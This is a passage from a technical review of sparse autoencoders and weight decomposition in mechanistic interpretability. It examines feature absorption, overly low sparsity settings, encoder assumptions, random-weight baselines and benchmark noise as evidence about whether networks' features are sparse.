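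On the toy model of superposition, this method recovered the columns with cosines of 1.000 and almost no shrinkage. The researchers then inserted a matrix that passes its input on unchanged. In the two-dimensional version, the method divided this matrix into two pieces, the minimum possible, even though the data had five features. A method that decomposes activations could keep adding narrower latents for such a layer, but this method's pieces must add up to the original weights. Parameter decomposition can therefore give a dense answer for part of a network, which a TopK SAE with a small K cannot do.

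The two methods disagree about the network with 100 functions. The attribution-based method split the network's output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that mostly act together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50. They had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, but now think theirs is more accurate and attribute the other result to a poor choice of k. When they made their own sparsity penalty too strong, however, the output matrix also split into roughly one piece per function, and the network's output became less accurate. The number of parts a researcher finds therefore depends on how heavily the method weights sparsity, though a loss of accuracy gives some warning that the weight is too high.

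Decomposing the weights instead of the activations does not give a unique answer either, since a matrix of rank 50 can be divided into 50 matrices of rank one in infinitely many ways. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by requiring each weight component to read or write features found in the activations, and demonstrate their method on the language model Qwen-3-8B. Their decomposition of the weights therefore depends on how they decompose the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) keeps the requirement that each input use as few components as possible.

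### How much a reader can follow

A researcher might set these problems aside and prefer sparse answers because people can follow only a few parts at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a version of this argument to defend independent additivity. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could understand the whole dictionary if that meant checking how each latent interacts with every other.

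The limits of human memory are a good reason to present results sparsely, but they give no reason to think that the network's mechanisms are sparse, because they had no influence on how the network learned. If people could hold twice as much in mind, a method based on this argument would allow more active latents, but the network would be the same.

The argument doesn't require a sparse method either. A researcher could measure the contributions of 5,000 parts, show the ten largest, and keep the rest available for checking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a related virtue, local decodability, which lets a reader look up one part of an explanation without working through the whole. An explanation with this property can be very long and still usable. The SAE for GPT-2, by contrast, has about 65 active latents per token, already more than anyone can keep in mind at once.

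A short summary of a network is accurate only if the parts it omits matter little. If 1,000 parts contribute equally, a summary that shows ten of them covers 1% of the total and gives the reader a clear but misleading picture. Whether an accurate short summary exists therefore depends on the network.

A short description is also not always easy to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file does not obviously help anyone understand the original, so they count only some compressions as explanations.

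### Understanding without sparsity

Researchers who use machine learning to discover physical laws have had a similar debate. They often search for equations with few terms and call the results interpretable. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) argues that a short equation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a mechanism.

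To show that it is not sufficient, they imagine a method that recovers an equation for how a substance spreads through a fluid. Three of its terms describe familiar processes: the flow carries the substance along, the substance diffuses, and it reacts. The fourth multiplies the concentration by the size of its gradient. That term is just as short as the others, but nobody knows what process it stands for. Similarly, Kepler published simple laws of planetary motion in 1619, but he could not say why they held. Newton derived them from his mechanics about 70 years later.

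Rowan and Doostan illustrate the other half of the claim with a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material, which another team had found with a neural network. The formula is complicated, with nested exponentials and logarithms, but engineers know what it represents and where it belongs in the theory of materials. They would call it interpretable even if it were an ordinary dense neural network.

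This example shows that we can understand what a part is for without a sparse description of it. It is less convincing about mechanisms, because someone who knows only that the formula gives the stored energy can't say how a particular deformation leads to a particular value. Interpretability researchers usually want to know both what a part is for and how it works. They also lack an established theory of neural networks comparable to mechanics, so they can't yet derive a latent from known principles as Newton derived Kepler's laws.

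Rowan and Doostan still see a use for sparse equations. Physicists are more likely to one day derive a short equation than a large neural network from basic principles, so finding a short equation keeps that possibility open. They doubt this benefit applies to relationships that scientists measure but never derive, such as how a particular material responds to force. An SAE latent could be of either kind. A latent that is active on few inputs and has no known role is in the same position as the fourth term in the fluid equation.

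## What does a sparse autoencoder find when the assumption does not fit?

A latent with no known role may reflect something in the network, or it may be a product of the SAE's training objective. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers test SAEs on synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves and can compare the latents with them. These tests show that an SAE can reconstruct its input accurately from a few active latents that don't match the true features, sometimes even when those features really are sparse.

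### Feature absorption

Suppose a network stores "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions. Every dog is an animal, so the activation vector is the sum of the two directions on dog inputs and the "animal" direction alone on other animals. The faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature, with both active on dogs and only the "animal" latent active on other animals.

A different dictionary reconstructs the same vectors equally well. Its "dog" latent has a direction that combines "dog" and "animal", so that latent alone can reconstruct a dog input. The encoder for its "animal" latent subtracts the "dog" component from the "animal" component, which gives 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs. The "dog" latent has absorbed part of the "animal" feature, so the latent that appears to represent all animals excludes dogs.

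If a third of animal inputs are dogs, the faithful code has an average L0 of 1.33 on animal inputs, and the absorbed code has an average of 1. The L1 penalty also favours absorption. On a dog input, the faithful code has an L1 norm of 2. The absorbed code has a norm of about 1.41, because its single latent has to be √2 to rebuild the sum with a direction of length one. Partial absorption helps too. If the "dog" direction includes a fraction δ of the "animal" direction, the norm on dogs is

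(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. Training can therefore move from the faithful dictionary to the absorbed one in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. A TopK SAE has no penalty to lower, but absorption frees one of its K active latents on every dog input, and the SAE can use that latent to reduce its error elsewhere.

Researchers have found what looks like absorption in a published SAE for one of Google's Gemma models. One latent seems to track whether a token starts with S, but it doesn't activate on the token "short". Gaps like this matter if someone uses a latent as a detector. In the example above, using the "animal" latent to search for animals would miss a third of them. A latent that seemed to track deception could also have gaps that aren't in its description.

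Absorption does not require the network to be dense, since both features in this example could be extremely rare. It happens because "dog" never occurs without "animal", whereas the uniqueness theorems require features to occur in varied combinations. For the same reason, the activation vectors alone can't show that the absorbed code is wrong. A network that stored "dog" as a single direction, with no separate "animal" component, could produce the same vectors. To distinguish the two networks, we would have to test whether later layers use "animal" on dog inputs.

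### Setting L0 too low

A related problem, feature hedging, occurs when an SAE has too few latents for the features in the data. If two features that usually occur together must share one latent, error is lowest when the latent points somewhere between them. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that the same mixing occurs in an SAE with enough latents if too few of them can be active at once.

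Suppose an input contains two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1, but the L0 limit allows only the first feature's latent to be active. The SAE does not reconstruct the second feature, so the squared error is 1. Tilting the first latent's direction by adding 0.1 times the second feature's direction reduces the error on this input to about 0.80. The tilt increases the error on other inputs only slightly, from 0 to about 0.01 when the first feature occurs alone and to about 0.02 when both latents are active.

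The benefit is proportional to the size of the tilt, and the harm is proportional to its square, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this argument to prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when some inputs have more than K active features. Training would therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

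They tested this with five features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an average L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features picked up a positive component of the first feature. When they made the correlation negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead.

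Negative mixing may be the more troubling kind, because many concepts in text exclude each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Strengthening that latent to steer the model would also push the model in the negative "Harry Potter" direction, which may not correspond to any concept.

According to the proof, mixing helps whenever features occur together, but in the experiments, features with zero correlation did not mix. This is probably because the proof leaves out the constants that a real SAE adds in its encoder and decoder. A constant can make up for the average strength of a missing feature, and mixing then helps only if the features are correlated.

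A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at a time. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, all of them mixed features. When the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

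These results suggest that if we don't know the right L0, it is safer to set it too high than too low. But researchers often favor a low L0 because fewer active latents are easier to read.

### Why the usual comparison hides the problem

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they count a design as better if it has lower error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could check this practice in the 50-feature experiment because they knew the correct dictionary and could build an SAE from it. With L0 limited to 5, the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE, with its mixed-up latents, had an error of 2.73, so a researcher who relied on the plot would reject the correct dictionary.

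The plot is misleading only when L0 is below the true number of active features. But researchers don't know that number for a language model, so they can't tell which part of the plot to trust.

To help find the true L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different measure, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of dictionary directions. If many latents contain a little of the same extra feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if two latents at right angles each gain a component of 0.3 along the same third direction, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.09. In the 50-feature experiment, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions.

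They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs with an L0 around 200 also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a known property of the text from a few latents. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

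The measure is better at showing that L0 is too low than at finding the best value. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may not be a single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. The proof that mixing raises the average cosine also assumes that the true features are at right angles. If a network stores related concepts in similar directions, the correct dictionary might not have the lowest average cosine.

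Even 200 would be only 0.6% of the latents. The result supports the expectation of sparsity but counts against the degree of sparsity most researchers have assumed.

### Concepts with the wrong shape

Even with a suitable L0, an SAE can miss a concept because of the shape of the region where the concept's activation vectors lie. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examined the region of activation space where each latent can be active, and worked out which assumptions must hold for each encoder's latents to match single concepts.

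A latent in a ReLU SAE is active when a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries exceeds a threshold, so it is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along a line, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any latent that is active on the middle concept is also active on at least one of the others. We could still identify the middle concept from two latents, one active beyond 1.5 and the other beyond 2.5, since only the first is active on it, but neither latent would represent only that concept.

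In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active depends on how its reading compares with those of the other latents. This makes the regions where a latent is active more flexible, but they depend mostly on a vector's direction, not its length. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, however complicated.

| Encoder (Hindupur and colleagues) | What it assumes about concepts | Concepts it can miss |
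|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts that lie between or among others |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions | Concepts that differ mainly in distance from the origin, or that need more than K dimensions |
| SpaDE | Concepts are far apart in ordinary distance | Concepts that overlap or lie close together |

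The researchers tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters where a straight line could separate them from the rest and others where no line could. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified the points in separable clusters perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on inseparable clusters. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both.

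Another dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for all five, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the number of dimensions it varied in. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better, using more latents for clusters that varied in more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle both cases. It gives each latent a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The latent's score is the negative squared distance from the input to its prototype, times a constant. Sparsemax then replaces the scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. For instance, scores of −0.1, −0.3 and −2 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while scores of −0.1, −1.5 and −2 become 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents therefore depends on how many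 prototypes are near the input and doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

SpaDE's best latents identified both kinds of two-dimensional cluster perfectly. It also had the latents that best matched single parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial language, and single object classes in an image model. But it sometimes split one concept across several latents, and the researchers don't claim it is the best design in general.

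These tests also define a concept differently from the linear representation hypothesis. They treat it as a cluster, with each input belonging to only one, whereas the hypothesis treats it as a direction that can combine with others. A text can be French, formal and about music at once. SpaDE's latents must add up to one, so they would have to divide that total among these properties or represent particular combinations of them. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only concepts that exclude one another. Their experiments show that the encoder affects which concepts an SAE can find, but they don't establish which encoder suits a language model.

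### Tokens that depend on one another

An SAE's loss assumes independence across tokens, which is implausible for text. To measure how strongly tokens depend on one another in two language models, Lubana and colleagues reconstructed each activation vector as closely as possible from the vectors at earlier tokens. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. The pattern of correlations also changed with position in the text, unlike in an artificial signal they built to have the same statistics throughout.

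An SAE can represent continuity despite the independence assumption. A latent for "French" can be active at every token of a French text if every activation vector contains that feature. But the prior doesn't favor codes that persist from one token to the next.

A limit on L0 can do more direct harm. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activation vectors near some point vary in K or more dimensions, an SAE with K active latents and low error must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring vectors. Suppose a network stores the days of the week around a circle and K is one. A single latent can reproduce only points along one ray from the origin, and the ray crosses the circle once. To reproduce the whole circle well, the SAE needs many latents, each covering a short stretch, and its code does not show that the stretches join up. Since the activation vectors of language models vary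 in more dimensions later in a text, a K that is large enough at the beginning may be too small by the end.

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis as a replacement, which divides each activation vector into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention mechanism estimates the predictable part by taking a weighted average over earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE encoder then describes what remains. The method requires sparsity and assumes independence across tokens only for the novel part.

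Lubana and colleagues trained this method and several standard SAEs on a billion tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. On web text, the new method and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance, but their codes were very different. The researchers split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured how closely the similarities between tokens in each part matched those in the codes, with 1 meaning the same pattern. The new method's predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow part. The standard SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 on the slow part and 0.54 on the fast part.

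Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, but the researchers did know some of the structure of the text they gave it. In 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, predictable codes were much more alike for two tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events, while the SAE codes of most pairs of tokens had little in common. The researchers also used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. When they grouped words by the similarity of their codes, the groups from the predictable codes fit the correct reading, and those from the SAE codes fit the misleading one.

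These results show that standard SAEs give little weight to some of the information in the activation vectors. They are weaker evidence that the new method finds the network's own parts. A weighted average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the network does, so some of the smoothness comes from the method's design. The predictable code is also not trained to be sparse, which makes its latents harder to interpret individually. Lubana and colleagues add that the independence of the novel part is still a questionable assumption.

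### When recovery is provable

Some failures disappear if the features are sparse enough. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed an SAE with no bias terms and no L1 penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. They assumed that each feature is independently absent with probability S, and that the overlap between any two feature directions is zero or negative. They proved that as S approaches 1, the dictionary with the lowest error consists of the true feature directions, and its latents equal the true strengths. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

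This is because when features are extremely rare, almost every input with any features has only one, and the ReLU then removes the interference, as in the toy models of superposition.

When several features are active, an SAE can get their strengths wrong even if it has the right directions. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the three features.

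Both the sparsity prior and the SAE's encoder contribute to this error. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same activation vector as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which are each 0.3 lower. No method can distinguish the two lists from the vector alone, and a preference for sparsity selects the second, which is wrong. The encoder adds to the error because it computes the code in one pass and misses the second feature as well. Better optimisation could fix the encoder's part of the error but not the prior's.

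The condition that S approaches 1 is hard to meet when there are many features. If each of 200 features is absent 99% of the time, about 60% of inputs still contain two or more. If each is absent 99.9% of the time, fewer than 2% do. With a million features, each would have to be absent more than 99.9999% of the time for the average number active to fall below one. The SAEs for language models discussed above have dozens or hundreds of latents active on each token.

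The condition on overlaps also limits how many features the theorem can cover. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can all have zero or negative overlap with one another, so in 4,096 dimensions the theorem covers no more than 8,192 features. It does not apply to a network that stores a million features in that space. In Cui and colleagues' synthetic experiment, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features as sparsity increased. This suggests that sparsity helps even when the theorem's conditions aren't met, but it doesn't prove exact recovery.

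For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight in the loss to the dimensions of the activation vector that mix the most features. On synthetic data, this brought the latents closer to the true strengths. On Pythia-160M, where they couldn't check the latents against true features, it raised the average score for predicting a latent's activity from a written description by about 4 percentage points.

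### What an optimal dictionary does with other data

The recovery theorems don't cover what an SAE returns when the data have some other structure. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumption about where the data came from. He studies the usual loss, squared error plus an L1 penalty, and asks what must be true of any dictionary and codes that minimise it. He lets the codes take their optimal values, so the results describe the objective and not the shortcomings of a one-pass encoder.

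One of his conditions relates the angle between two latents' directions to when the latents are active. It concerns the values of latent B on all inputs where latent A is off, rescaled by subtracting B's overall average and then dividing by that average, so that "off" becomes −1. If c is the cosine between the two directions, −c must lie within the range of these rescaled values. Otherwise, a small change to the dictionary and codes would lower the loss.

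The faithful dictionary for dogs and animals fails this test. Whenever the "animal" latent is off, the "dog" latent is off too, so the only value in the range is −1. The condition then requires c to be 1, so the two directions would have to be the same, but they are at right angles. More generally, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that is active only when another one is. The absorbed dictionary passes. Its two latents are never active together, and each is sometimes on and sometimes off while the other is off, so both ranges include the required value of about −0.71. Absorption is therefore a property of the best solution, so better training would not remove it.

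By the same condition, a faithful code can fail to be optimal when features are dense. Suppose every text in a dataset is about science, history or both, with the three cases equally common, and the network stores the two topics at right angles. A faithful code has an average L0 of 1.33. When its "science" latent is off, its "history" latent is always on, with a value of 0.5 on the scale above. The condition requires 0, so this code isn't optimal.

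A better solution uses the decoder's constant vector to represent a text about both topics. One latent then subtracts history and the other subtracts science. The reconstruction is still exact, but average L0 is only 0.67. Each latent represents the absence of a topic and is active on one third of the texts, even though each topic is present in two thirds of them. Someone who looked only at L0 would conclude that the topics were sparse.

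Other kinds of data cause less trouble. Features pass the test if switching one off leaves the full range of the others unchanged, as with independent sparse features. Mutually exclusive categories also pass if the network stores them at right angles, or at any angle if each category is absent at least half the time. This may partly explain why SAEs find so many latents that resemble categories. The objective tends to preserve categories and break up hierarchies, so a list of separate categories is weak evidence that the network has no hierarchy.

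Dorrell also finds that as a dictionary becomes extremely wide, the optimal solution divides the data more and more finely, until every ray of data has its own latent. Splitting in a wide SAE therefore does not show that the network itself draws such fine distinctions.

All these conditions depend on which features occur together in the data. When Dorrell tested real SAEs, they satisfied the conditions on their training dataset but increasingly violated them on less similar datasets. Two SAEs trained on the same network with different texts could therefore have different optimal dictionaries, even though the network's features are the same.

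## Does a sparse autoencoder's success confirm the assumption?

An SAE can return the wrong dictionary and still seem to work well. Researchers often defend the sparsity assumption by pointing out that SAEs reconstruct activation vectors from a few latents, that people can interpret many of those latents, and that some help detect concepts or change a model's behaviour. How much these results support the assumption depends on how likely they would be if it were false.

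### Sparse latents are no evidence of sparse features

A TopK SAE's latents are sparse on any input, including random noise, because the researcher imposed the sparsity. Using that sparsity as evidence that the network has sparse features is therefore circular.

The other kinds of success are not guaranteed in this way, because training does not directly reward readable or useful latents and cannot always reach a low error at a given L0. One experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), compares SAEs trained on sparse data with SAEs trained on Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The sparse data were 256-dimensional vectors generated from 512 features, with about five active at a time. At the same explained variance (the share of the variation that the reconstruction accounts for), the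 codes for the sparse data were much sparser.

The trade-off between error and sparsity therefore reflects something about the data. But when the researchers first passed both datasets through a small network with random weights, most of the difference disappeared. The outputs of such a network seem to look fairly sparse whatever the input. So to interpret a good result on a language model, we need a null baseline, which is a version of the method without the supposed source of its success.

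### Good reconstruction from the wrong dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these vectors. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. All four SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data, so a wrong L0 cannot explain the results.

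When all features were equally common, every design except TopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These unequal frequencies make the high explained variance less surprising. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE that found only those could explain roughly half the variance. It could explain some of the rest with latents that mix several rare features.

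Korznikov and colleagues credit TopK's success to its stronger prior, since a hard limit on the number of active features in every input leaves training less room to settle on some other dictionary. But in the version with equal frequencies, that number varies between inputs, mostly from 11 to 29, while TopK allows 20 every time. BatchTopK fixes only the average, which describes these data better, and it recovered almost nothing, so accuracy does not explain TopK's success. That success is evidence for the claim about method, but it does not show that the prior describes the data accurately.

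Reconstruction is still somewhat useful for comparing SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic dataset whose features form hierarchies and correlate with one another. With K set to 20, the designs ranked in the same order by variance explained and by how close they came to the true directions, and TopK was first on both.

Comparisons between different values of L0 can mislead badly, though. In an eight-dimensional toy model, Bal found that a TopK SAE with K = 13 had an error about 34 times lower than one with K = 4, but it recovered only 11% of the features that the toy model represented, while the K = 4 SAE recovered all of them.

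Even a latent with the right direction may fail to respond to its feature. Bal followed the common practice of counting a feature as recovered if a latent's direction was close to the feature's direction or its exact opposite. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated when their feature was present. The toy model had stored some features in opposite directions, so one latent could match both features of a pair but activate for only one. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 failed to activate. A latent can therefore be useless as a detector even when reconstruction error is low and its direction matches the feature's.

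### Training with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three null baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while training adjusts the thresholds and the dictionary.

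The comparison covered reconstruction and three other measures. The interpretability score measured how accurately a written description of a latent predicted which of 100 passages activated it. Sparse probing used one latent or five to detect a known concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to test whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

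The best baselines came close to the trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The table gives more detail for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE (Korznikov and colleagues) | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
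| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does poorly on editing. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would presumably score about 0.5, so 0.55 is a weak result. In a later layer of the same model, the trained SAE scored only 0.51, and we can learn very little from a tie at that level.

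The soft-frozen decoder does better on editing, but it is also less random than it may seem. In this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. A dictionary direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still move until its cosine with a feature is about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the region that the dictionary directions can reach. That rules out a close match, but a latent can still contain a substantial part of a feature. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, which is harder to explain by partial overlap.

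The encoder also trains freely in both decoder baselines. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so they cannot show that the dictionary directions are right. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so learning when latents should activate matters for interpretability scores.

The researchers made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a baseline, across two models and three layers. The trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent, and in 20 on editing. Trained SAEs are usually better, but often by too little to establish that they have found the network's features.

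Korznikov and colleagues also ran the baselines for TopK, and these again came close to the trained version. They conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data does not carry over to language models. This does not follow from their own argument, because if the measures cannot detect whether an SAE has found the right features, similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

### Readable latents in untrained transformers

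Heap and colleagues removed the learning from the network instead of from the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with K = 32 on Pythia transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models with their weights from before training, and versions in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

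The control experiment used a trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at each occurrence, so the same token had no consistent vector.

The researchers scored the interpretability of 100 latents from each SAE in much the same way as Korznikov and colleagues. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Earlier work on single-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random versions, so the overlap does not occur in every network.

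One explanation is that the sparsity comes from the text, since most words are rare. If an embedding x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths z along new directions. The control's low scores fit this explanation, because fresh noise breaks the link between a word and its vector. Random networks may also add apparent sparsity, as in the experiment with Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

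The latents differed between trained and untrained models. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". In the trained version, one latent's description referred to economic development, business and growth. The researchers measured this difference by calculating how widely each latent's activity was spread over distinct tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions well.

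An SAE trained on a transformer with random weights may describe its activation vectors correctly, because they contain traces of individual words. This puts the words at the lowest level of Shi and colleagues' scale of claims about features. Readable latents are therefore some evidence that the activation vectors have sparse structure, but that structure may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned to compute.

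The researchers became more cautious as they revised the paper. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the latest version, they say they are not claiming that SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random transformer contains. They conclude that average interpretability scores cannot establish that an SAE has found learned computations.

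### What a tie with a baseline means

A defender of SAEs can accept all these results and still believe that the latents match real features. If the right dictionary and a partly random one would both score well, a good score is weak evidence for the right dictionary, but it is not evidence against it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an SAE has found a network's features, and that it has a 95% chance of passing some test if it has found them and a 90% chance if it has not. A pass would raise our estimate to about 51%, and a failure would lower it to about 33%, so even a test that most baselines pass can help eliminate bad SAEs.

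A tie can also come from an imprecise measure. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such measures, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from SAEBench. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For probing with one latent, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the difference was still not statistically significant.

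A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five, and its threshold is only 0.004. If partly random SAEs also tied with trained ones on this version, the tie would be much more informative.

Other measures in the collection have worse problems. Two of them test whether removing selected latents affects the intended concept without affecting others. When Chanin removed the 500 most relevant latents, both scores declined as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. When many latents were removed, one of the two was also negatively correlated with the true quality of SAEs on synthetic data. So if a trained SAE scores below a baseline on such a measure, that doesn't necessarily mean it learned worse latents.

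### Usefulness on practical tasks

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking whether SAEs help with tasks people care about. If a concept corresponds to a latent, SAEs should be particularly helpful for detecting it when labelled examples are scarce. Picking one latent as a detector means choosing from only 16,384 rules. With 1,000 examples, the learning-theory bound for a finite class of that size guarantees that training error is within about 0.08 of true error. An ordinary linear classifier on 2,304 activation entries has a VC dimension of 2,305, which is too large for a useful guarantee from 1,000 examples.

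Kantamneni and colleagues tested this expectation in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They used the latents to detect concepts when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels contained errors, or the test examples differed from the training examples. SAEs did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed able to reveal spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple baselines gave similar results.

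These are better tests of the assumption than a comparison with plentiful clean data, because correct latents should have given SAEs an advantage. SAEs had no consistent advantage, which is some evidence against their having separate latents for these concepts. It is weaker evidence against sparse features, since the SAEs may have missed features that exist, or the concepts people chose to label may not be among the features the network uses.

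In *AxBench*, also from 2025, Wu and colleagues compared methods for steering a model (making it discuss or avoid a topic) and for detecting topics in text. They used Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Well-written prompts steered the models most reliably, followed closely by retraining the full model. Simple statistical methods were best at detection. SAEs did worse on both tasks.

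*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes the steering result, although its abstract describes the work as a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen report that SAEs perform about as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights, if researchers select and label the latents properly. If so, SAEs scored poorly in *AxBench* partly because of how researchers chose latents, and the dictionaries contained better ones. This makes the earlier failure less damaging, but a useful steering direction does not have to be one of the network's own features. In Bal's toy model, some latents that never activated for a feature could still steer it.

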